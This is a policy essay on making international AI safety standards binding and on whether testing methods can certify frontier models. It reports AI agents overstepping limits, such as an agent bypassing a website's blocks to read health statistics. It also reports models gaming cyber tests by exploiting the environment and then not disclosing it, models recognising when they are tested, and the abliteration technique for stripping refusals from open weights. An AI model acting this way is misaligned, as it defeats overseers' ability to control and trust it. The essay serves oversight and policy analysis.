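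Without limits, officials tend to keep too many findings secret, because publishing a dangerous finding might get them into trouble and classifying a harmless one rarely does. Developers may also prefer to keep embarrassing results quiet. CAISI has stopped publishing, which shows how little information the public may end up with. One safeguard would be to publish every finding unless an official gave written reasons for a higher tier, and to review those reasons after a fixed time.

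The public rating also needs some detail to be useful. OpenAI says that evaluators should disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, and how they checked the results. Charnock and colleagues go further, calling for detailed public reports from embedded evaluators at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive passages but not criticism, and the evaluators would say whether the missing passages affected their conclusions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written after the Hugging Face breach, similarly states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text points out. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement is much better than an unexplained gap.

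### Could an international staff keep the third tier?

National governments issue security clearances, mostly to their own citizens. NATO members share secrets by each vetting their own people under common rules. This works tolerably well among allies, though in 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm, a former defence ministry official, of passing NATO secrets to Russia.

A body that included both the United States and China would have a much harder time. Each government would suspect the other of placing spies among the staff. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying, and Chinese officials would probably have that in mind if an international inspector asked to see DeepSeek's unreleased models.

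The body could avoid holding classified details by leaving the testing to national institutes. CAISI would test American models, a Chinese institute would test Chinese ones, and each would report an agreed rating. But a country such as Kenya would have to trust both countries' results without checking them, roughly as it does now.

Technology might eventually allow testing without revealing secrets. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would confirm a container held weapons plutonium without showing inspectors the secret details. For AI, a sealed computing system could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. The tools would also help little with the open-ended work that reviewers did at OpenAI, where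 much of the value came from reading code and talking to engineers.

### Who could see the most

An industry-funded body could probably get the deepest access to models. Developers could grant it by contract, or Congress could make it a condition of membership. The government could clear some of the body's American staff, as it does for defence contractors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a small cleared group within the intelligence agencies that would use secret information about threats to improve the tests, while the body kept control of writing them. With those arrangements, a government-supervised American body could handle all three tiers. The companies' own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no government supervisor, would have trouble getting beyond the second.

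National institutes have the advantage when a test depends on government secrets. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that government testing should be mandatory before the most advanced models are released, citing governments' expertise and sensitive data. Microsoft develops AI itself, so this rule might one day delay its own products.

Links between the institutes would not give them all the same access. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States belong to both the international network and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they already have channels for classified material. Kenya and Singapore lack these channels and would probably receive only the ratings. Even Britain's position is insecure, because the White House has been deciding who may use new American models (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, July 2026). A British law on access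 would give Britain little power over a model that an American company used only in its own offices.

An intergovernmental body would have the least access, since it would get only what its members allowed. That matters less for a design like the International AI Organization, which would inspect national regulators and could leave inspection of the models to them. It would still need to know whether a regulator had examined the internal work of its country's developers. The US government could require access to OpenAI's internal agents by law, or OpenAI could invite outsiders to examine them. So far, the public accounts of findings from such examinations have come from the outsiders OpenAI invited.

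## How an international standard is made binding

Even testers with full access can only report what they find. A standard binds a developer only if somebody acts on the report and the developer loses something by ignoring it. The international agreements that developers signed in late 2026 contain very few provisions for either.

### Promises without penalties

Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. Developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already gives testers a week does not have to give them longer.

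Six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the declaration on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain and Japan appear on the list that the Government of the Netherlands published a day later. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, which is fair because it sets no deadlines, no penalties and no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

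The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This clause could matter more later, because a company that had signed would find it awkward to oppose such a standard, but a government would have to adopt the standard first.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on December 4, are less demanding. King Charles met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then worked out ten principles in confidential talks with participants. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and for caution at the frontier. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) states that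 the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". No tester could measure a model against a principle of caution. Google and Nvidia took part after staying out of the Paris Call, perhaps because the principles commit them to little.

Six companies signed the White House accord of September, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December, the president's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by December 31, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by January 31. By February, anyone will be able to ask which of the six have hired an auditor, but LaCasse adds that nobody knows what happens to a company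 that misses the deadlines.

A specific promise can also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and it could try to treat a broken safety promise the same way. It would have to show that the promise was clear and that customers cared about it. A promise such as "We will hire an outside evaluator by December 31" might qualify.

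Governments have had the same difficulty regulating nuclear material, aviation, money laundering and banking. They made international rules binding in four different ways, each of which depends on conditions that only partly hold for AI.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries under treaties they have signed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by auditing records, measuring material, sealing containers and installing cameras. They look for the loss of enough material to make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium.

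If a country breaks its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot impose sanctions itself, so Trager and colleagues classify it as an ambiguous case of enforcement.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards have had mixed results. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while passing inspections at the sites it had declared. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors go beyond declared sites, though countries can decline to sign it. The agency's board referred North Korea to the UN Security Council in April 1993, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb. Sanctions on Iran, which began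 in December 2006, helped produce the 2015 deal limiting its nuclear programme. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018. Most countries that accepted safeguards never built a nuclear weapon, although many of them probably wouldn't have built one anyway.

The IAEA's safety standards, unlike its treaty inspections, are mostly voluntary. They cover matters such as reactor design and radiation protection, and they bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. Elsewhere they are recommendations until a government writes them into law. A politician who calls for "an IAEA for AI" might therefore mean a body whose inspectors have a treaty right of entry, or one that only publishes recommendations.

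The nuclear field also has a binding convention that requires countries to give early notice of accidents that could affect others. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union was late to tell its neighbours. Governments had adopted the convention by September, and it took effect the next month. Evidently, governments can agree quickly on warnings after a bad enough accident, even when they will not accept binding rules on design. A similar convention for AI could have shortened Australia's three-month wait to hear about the Medicare breach, if it covered incidents that did no physical harm.

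Countries accepted safeguards partly because they wanted nuclear technology. Since 1992 the main suppliers have sold reactors and fuel to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if inspectors can check all the buyer's nuclear material, with an exception for India. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, because very few companies can make them and the US government already controls their export. It could allow exports only to buyers that accept inspection. This might well work on a Gulf state that wants a data centre. It would work less well on China, which makes its own chips, and other countries could not use it to put pressure on the United States.

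AI inspectors would also have less to count than nuclear inspectors do. They could count chips, but a trained model has no physical quantity to track, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Someone could copy the model's weights onto a drive and leave the original in place.

### Aviation audits

In December 1944, governments signed the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It obliges each country to accept other countries' pilot licences and aircraft certificates if they were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. Even under this treaty, a country can depart from a standard by notifying ICAO of the difference.

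For decades nobody systematically checked whether countries enforced the standards. The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, and ICAO made its own audits compulsory in 1999. ICAO's auditors examine governments rather than airlines, checking, for example, whether a country has adequate laws and enough trained inspectors. ICAO publishes the scores.

Thailand's case shows how the sanction works. In 2015 ICAO auditors found that Thai officials had certified airlines without proper checks, and ICAO published a safety warning that June. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The United States did not restore the rating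 until April 2025. Other countries, rather than ICAO, imposed the flight restrictions, which gave Thailand's own airlines a strong reason to want a stricter regulator.

A strong regulator can still approve a dangerous product. The US aviation authority had an excellent reputation when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model a day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. Countries that accept one another's AI tests should probably keep the same right to act on their own evidence.

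Complying with aviation standards is worthwhile because an airline that cannot land abroad loses much of its business. AI developers also want foreign customers, and the proposal to certify countries relies on that. But a ban on a foreign model would be harder to enforce, because people can reach it over the internet, while an airliner has to land at an airport where officials can see it. A regulator could still stop companies and government departments from buying the model, and they account for much of the revenue. American developers could withstand the loss of those sales longer than a Thai airline could withstand the loss of foreign routes, because their home market is so large.

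### Public lists of weak countries

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. It has no treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. Officials from other countries review each member's laws and, since 2013, also grade how well those laws work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on one of two public lists, the "grey list" for those under closer monitoring and the "blacklist" for the worst cases.

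The lists have prompted governments to act. FATF listed 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 all of them had made enough changes to be removed. South Africa joined the grey list in February 2023, completed 22 required actions and left in October 2025. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

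Banks do most of the enforcing. A London bank has to ask more questions about a customer from a listed country, and it may turn the customer away to avoid the extra work. Brookings cites this blacklisting as evidence that an international standard can be compulsory in practice without being law.

FATF's method of reviewing and listing countries has two weaknesses that would carry over to AI. First, a government can pass the right laws but catch few criminals, and an AI developer could similarly publish an impressive safety framework and ignore it. Second, powerful countries can avoid being listed. In 2016, reviewers gave the United States their lowest grade for preventing people from hiding who owned a company, but FATF never put it on either of its lists.

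AI has no equivalent of the London bank yet. The big cloud companies could refuse to host models from developers on a list, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build frontier models or have invested in companies that do. Insurers would be better placed to enforce a standard because they lose money when a customer's AI causes damage. If they charged businesses more for using an unassessed model, its developer would have a reason to get it assessed. To set those premiums, insurers would need a standard and enough claims data to show that meeting it reduces losses.

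### Bank rules that each country enacts

The rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision bind a bank only after its own country's regulator or parliament enacts them. The central bank governors of ten leading economies founded the committee at the end of 1974, months after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks unpaid. Brookings incorrectly dates the committee to after the 2008 financial crisis.

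The Basel Committee's 1988 accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 million in ordinary business loans needed $8 million of its own to absorb losses. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the rule. After 2008 the committee wrote much stricter standards, known as Basel III.

The accord began in January 1987, when the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital rule that they might also apply to foreign banks in New York and London. Japanese banks held relatively little capital but wanted to do business in both cities, and Japan joined the agreement within months. The other members followed in July 1988.

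Countries have also weakened the rules when enacting them. In December 2014 the committee's reviewers graded the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", and the EU suffered no penalty. In 2019 US regulators excused many mid-sized banks from a Basel rule on keeping enough cash and easily sold assets. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in a run in March 2023. Regulators would have seen the problem earlier under the rule, though it might not have saved the bank.

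The Basel Committee's approach to banking standards is the closest precedent for OpenAI's September plan, under which institutes would write common standards and each government would decide whether to enact them. This approach needs no treaty, so experts can update a rule without renegotiating one, but it does need national regulators. Banking supervisors already existed when the Basel Committee began, whereas the United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI. Starting with two jurisdictions also looks possible in principle, because few developers could realistically refuse a test that both the United States and the EU required.

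### Laws that could carry a standard

Some laws already have provisions that could accommodate an international AI standard. The American ones are state laws that apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Main duties begin | How a standard could enter | Maximum fine | Express power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Through the safety framework that each large developer must publish and follow | $1 million per violation | None |
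| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Through a similar framework, and possibly through rules from a new state office | $1 million for a first violation | None |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Through a similar framework and a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Through a European standard that gives developers a presumption of compliance | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if a risk is serious |
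| Australia's plan | No date | Through a duty to comply with updated standards | Not announced | Not announced |

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The developer must then follow its published framework and may not make false statements about doing so. If OpenAI wrote that it would follow an international standard on biological risk, breaking the standard would break California law. But OpenAI could instead write that it had considered the standard and preferred its own method. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this objection in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, arguing that the state laws don't guarantee that a framework is any good.

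New York might be able to close this gap. Its law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could perhaps name a standard that frameworks must meet, if the courts read its authority broadly enough.

Illinois law also requires an auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with it and to explain each failure (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The developer also chooses and presumably pays the auditor, much as bond issuers choose and pay credit rating agencies. An international standard for these audits would at least make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, because every auditor would have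 to run the same checks.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in all of them. That standard is fragile, since the Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind and Congress could override them. The states' fines are also tiny for the largest developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while a company with $20 billion in revenue would risk up to $600 million under the EU's 3% rule.

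The state laws also do not cover some of the events that prompted the calls for new standards. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but its definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition probably would not cover OpenAI's agent getting around a website's blocks and reading Australian health statistics.

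An international standard would usually enter the EU system through the European standards organisations, which can adopt an ISO text as their own. The presumption of compliance begins only after the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it. If no suitable standard is ready in time, the Commission can write common specifications itself. Of the laws already in force, the EU's gives a standard the most weight.

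Australia announced its plan to regulate frontier AI on November 10, along with the findings of its review of the Medicare breach. Frontier developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that a new regulator would work with the country's AI Safety Institute and could impose significant penalties. The government was also considering making it an offence to fail to prevent harm.

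The duty to keep up with standards could be the most direct way to make an international standard legally binding. It would also let foreign experts change Australian law by revising the standard. For that reason, Australian regulations can normally refer to a standard only as it stood on a particular date, unless parliament has agreed otherwise. The new law would have to explicitly allow regulations to adopt later revisions, or the regulator would be enforcing an outdated version.

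### A failed test on day 12

Suppose a developer submits a model for testing 30 days before launch. Governments and developers have agreed that a model crosses the threshold for biological risk if it enables untrained people to plan dangerous work as well as trained biologists. On day 12, with 18 days left before launch, testers find that the version without safeguards crosses the threshold.

Under a voluntary agreement with the developer, UK AISI phones the company the same day and spends a few days repeating the test. It might suggest stronger filters and offer to attack them before launch. Eighteen days could be enough, since that is how long it took Anthropic to train a new classifier for Fable 5 and the US government to test it and lift its restrictions. But Anthropic couldn't sell the model until it had satisfied the government, whereas this developer can launch on day 30 even if the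 filters are half finished. The institute can warn ministers, and a minister can call the chief executive, but neither can order a delay.

The companies' planned industry body, the Standards Authority, could ask the developer to wait, and its contract with members might allow it to withhold approval or expel a company that refused. But the other members compete with the developer and could gain a lot of money from each week of delay, so independent staff would have to make the decision. The developer might still sue under antitrust law. Under the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, the same test result would keep the model off the US market. If Congress copied FINRA's system, the developer could appeal to the federal supervisor and then to a court.

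**An intergovernmental body acting through states.** Under the September call, crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting. Even if diplomats met by day 20, only governments could act on what they decided. The developer's home government could order a pause if its law allowed one. Other governments could at most block sales in their own markets. Referral to the Security Council would be far too slow. Iran's case took about ten months to go from referral to sanctions, and North Korea's took 13 years.

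A treaty could avoid this by fixing the response in advance. For example, each member might have to order a pause within 48 hours once two institutes had confirmed a result, and the meeting would decide only when to lift it. If the home government did not order the pause, the body could publish the failure or withdraw the country's certificate. Either step would come months after launch and would mainly influence how the government handled the next model.

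**Linked institutes backed by law.** CAISI finds the problem and sends the result to UK AISI, which confirms it on day 14. CAISI then passes both results to a federal regulator with the emergency power that ARI proposes. The regulator's order takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours, on day 17, unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government asks, the order stays in force during an expedited hearing, but it expires if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period. The government must produce substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and matching results from two separate institutes would help. The European Commission could meanwhile open its own evaluation.

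ARI would prefer that the emergency order never be needed. It wants each developer's safety framework to set out when the company must stop, so the developer in this example should have paused on day 12 under its own rules. ARI's proposal also covers models in internal use, so cancelling the launch would not be enough.

The federal regulator that ARI proposes does not exist. Under the laws in force in early December 2026, the test result alone would not be a reportable incident in California. The developer could launch on day 30 if it published summaries of its own risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If it had promised in its framework never to release such a model without adequate safeguards, the state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. Only the EU could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

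The arrangements differ most on what happens if nobody has decided by day 30. The model goes on sale under a voluntary agreement or OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI, but stays off the market under compulsory certification. ARI's emergency order keeps it off the market for a while, after which the government has to persuade a court. Compulsory certification would therefore harm the developer most if the test was mistaken, while a voluntary agreement would give the public the least protection if the test was correct.

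### When the weights are already public

If testers find the problem after the developer has published the model's weights, none of the four arrangements can undo the release. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter overnight or switch the model off, but it has no such control over copies that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

They can also remove the safeguards inside the model. One method, abliteration, finds the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and edits the weights to suppress it. This takes little computing power compared with training. Signatories to the Paris Call acknowledge this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but the call does not commit them to any particular remedy.

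Governments could still ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take the model down, tell cloud companies to stop running it for customers, and forbid companies to build products on it. This would put off casual users and businesses, though a determined attacker would find another copy. For a public model, the most useful response to a failed test may be to protect likely targets, for example by asking suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully.

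A standard for open models has to apply before release, and testers should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Existing law partly supports this approach. California counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so a developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights. The EU exempts many open models from some duties, but not those with systemic risk. Neither requires a developer to get approval before release. A developer worried about misuse can leave dangerous biological information out of the training data. This is harder to reverse than a learned refusal, though an attacker with the right documents could try to train the knowledge back in.

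Market access gives governments less power over developers that release their models for free. If the EU bans a Chinese company's free model, the company loses no sales of that model, although it may lose paying customers for other services. A binding rule would have to come from the company's own government, or from a chip supplier that made safety a condition of sale.

Tests of closed models can at least provide some warning about open ones. The open Chinese models that UK AISI examined were only months behind closed models in cyber abilities. If the same were true in biology, which is uncertain, and a closed model crossed the threshold on day 12, governments would have less than a year to prepare for an open model that could do the same.

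## Whether testing methods are good enough to certify models

Institutes can get different results from the same test. In autumn 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same reading-comprehension test, and its scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%. If the pass mark had been 80%, the model's certification would have depended on which country tested it.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and would not certify individual models based on current methods. Hassabis would also make his tests binding only once they had proved robust. Others expect standards to improve the measurements. The industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025) wants evaluation science and longer-term standards to advance in parallel, and OpenAI helped found Appia to start writing assessment criteria now.

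The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are often talking about different kinds of standard. Institutes can agree on how to run and report a test long before anyone can justify the score a model should need to pass.

### Why one model gets several scores

An AI agent uses tokens as it works on a hacking task, and testers must cap how many it can use. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the cap changes a model's measured ability and even how fast the frontier seems to be moving. With the security company Irregular, the institute also found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyberattacks. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, giving models better access to tools consistently raised their cyber scores. A certificate based on a small token budget and basic tools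 would therefore be weak evidence of what a model could do for an attacker with a larger budget and better tools.

Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's ability, and a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak. The international network of institutes, now abbreviated NAAIMES, has published its first guidance for private evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends always scoring answers the same way, but lets testers adapt their prompts to each model when they want to know the most it can do. Identical prompts make comparisons between companies fairer, but for a dangerous ability, testers need to know the most a model can do, since an attacker won't stop at the institute's standard prompt.

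Tests also become saturated, meaning that the leading models complete nearly every task and the test no longer distinguishes between them. This would be a particular problem for Hassabis's plan, which uses benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier. A saturated benchmark would classify many ordinary models as frontier, so the plan depends on the frequent revisions he promises.

If a test's questions or answers leak into a model's training data, the model's score may partly reflect memorization. This problem, called contamination, can happen without the developer cheating, because popular tests are on the internet and much of the training data comes from there.

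Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 exercise, testers asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. The agent did so but called the task an "exercise" with a fictional character and warned against doing it irresponsibly. It might have refused a real request, in which case the test overstated the danger. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test understates the danger, and testers often can't tell which error they have made. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment, where it worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

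Some models get their scores by breaking the rules of the task. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for this tried to cheat in cyber tests, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often omitted it. A person or another program therefore has to read the record of each run to determine whether a success was real.

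### Three exercises by the institutes

The best evidence on whether government testers would agree comes from three joint exercises by the international network.

| Date | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Britain, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking |
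| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office, with variations by France and South Korea | Unnamed open and closed models | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages; hacking |

In 2024, three institutes got different scores for the same model even on a mathematics test that should have been straightforward. All three used a well-known set of primary-school word problems and showed the model eight worked examples first, but Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code, reviewed the model's answers together, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final number from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

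The reading comprehension scores were harder to reconcile because they differed through each team's choice of prompt, not through any mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3%. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5%. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining the prompt, and got 82.7%.

For the February 2025 exercise, the institutes translated about 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards held up outside English. An AI model graded the answers, and its results looked fairly similar across languages, but people who checked them found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The full report, *Improving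 Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), notes that some human graders also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The published figures come from a single run in each language, although trial runs had given consistent results.

The July 2025 exercise moved on to agents. In the part on fraud and private data, one agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and a weaker one in 14% to 35%. Two other AI models acted as judges. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, for example treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Errors this frequent could easily change whether an agent passes or fails.

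In the hacking part, three institutes ran two open models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than the prompt or the loss of a single tool. Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task named the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. On the easier of the two benchmarks, a keyword search suggested a fault in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, so the faults explain only some of the failures. The write-up's analysis also shows that higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance, but the closing list of findings mistakenly names Model F.

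Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to these models. One of them reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but mostly by repeating itself. UK AISI's later work on budgets seems to contradict this result, probably because newer models make better use of the extra tokens, as Seah and colleagues warned more capable models might. A standard that had fixed the limit at 2.5 million in July 2025 would have started to underestimate new models within a year. This is a good reason to keep such numbers out of formal standards, as Roberts and Ziosi recommend for fast-changing technical detail.

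The exercises also involved less independent repetition than the word "joint" suggests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Many of the others translated prompts or graded answers. In the fraud tests, Singapore ran the main experiment for everyone. This division of work is efficient, but it can't show whether a second institute starting from scratch would have reached the same result. None of the exercises focused on biological weapons, where a disagreement would matter most.

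The institutes did improve the testing, which supports the people who want to start on standards early. After the confusion of 2024, they agreed on prompts and software for the hacking tests before the February exercise, and spent less time afterwards working out why their results differed.

### Is 63% worse than 55%?

Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks. If those tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the 95% margin of error is

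1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points either way. The model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Now let two institutes each draw their own 100 tasks from the pool. One reports 55% and the other 63%. The margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 100) ≈ 0.136,

or about 14 points, so a gap of 8 points is well within the range of chance. They have not shown a real difference. But if the rules stop any model that scores 60% or more, the developer can launch in one country and not in the other.

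Lengthening the test to 1,000 tasks reduces the margin of error to about 3 points. This is practical with multiple-choice questions, but a realistic hacking task can take an expert a long time to build. Cybench, the harder hacking benchmark in the joint exercises, has 40 tasks, which gives a margin of about 15 points at a 60% success rate. Giving the model ten tries at each of 40 tasks isn't equivalent to giving it 400 tasks, because tries at the same task share that task's quirks. In the July exercise, attempts beyond about the fifth did not noticeably reduce uncertainty.

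A regulator could build the margin of error into its rule. To be confident that a model's true rate was below 60%, it would have to fail any model that scored above about 50% on 100 tasks. This would block a fair number of models that were actually under the limit, but it would give developers a reason to pay for longer tests, which have a smaller margin of error.

These calculations don't account for differences in method. In the 2024 reading test, Britain reported a margin of 0.4 points and the United States one of 0.3, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. More questions would have reduced the margins without changing the gap. If two institutes use the same 100 tasks, their scores can be compared more precisely because neither can draw an easier set, but a real gap between them would still reflect how they tested the model.

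### Better tests and fuller reports

Held-out tests are the standard way to avoid contamination, and the network's guidance is to keep questions or answers private. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes like the misnamed file. A developer may also see the questions if testers run them on its servers, so the body would need strict rules about logs or a steady supply of new tasks.

Fuller disclosure would help with the differences in method. If each institute published its prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts, readers could see why Britain and the United States disagreed about reading comprehension. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible while withholding dangerous material such as chemical and biological datasets. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), calls good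 reporting a precondition for meaningful oversight.

The institutes also discussed registering their plans before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results, as is common in medical trials. This would be useful here and deserves more attention than it gets. Without it, a government that wanted to protect a national company could try several prompts and publish only the most reassuring score.

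The guidance agreed so far falls well short of a certification standard. It grew out of a list of agreed practices and open questions that the network published in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It covers only existing tests that software can grade. A certifier would also need nearly all of what it leaves out, which includes agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, and the interpretation of results. After the meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute wrote that the network would pay particular attention to agents next.

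### Certifying the developer instead

Nguyen and colleagues would avoid much of the measurement problem by certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring system. An assessor would examine the company rather than score its model, asking whether the company watches what its agents do, who reads the alerts and how quickly, and whether a model under test can reach the internet.

Support has grown for assessing AI developers' practices as well as their models. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They want outside evaluators embedded in every frontier developer to assess its training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as its models. The evaluators would keep full editorial control, and their pay could not depend on what they found. Few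 existing methods cover both how an organisation builds and uses an AI system and the results the system produces, so Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assurance framework for outside assessors that covers both.

The failures of 2025 and 2026 are a rough test of the idea. Requiring testers to check the internet connection before each run would very probably have caught the configuration error behind Meta's incident. A yearly audit would have caught it only if the same error had occurred on the day of the audit.

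OpenAI's agents are a more complicated case. An assessor could have checked beforehand whether the company had a fast way to detect and report incidents like the Medicare breach. But METR and Redwood Research found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring by examining its code and questioning its engineers. An auditor who only read the monitoring policy and confirmed that a monitoring team existed might well have approved the monitoring.

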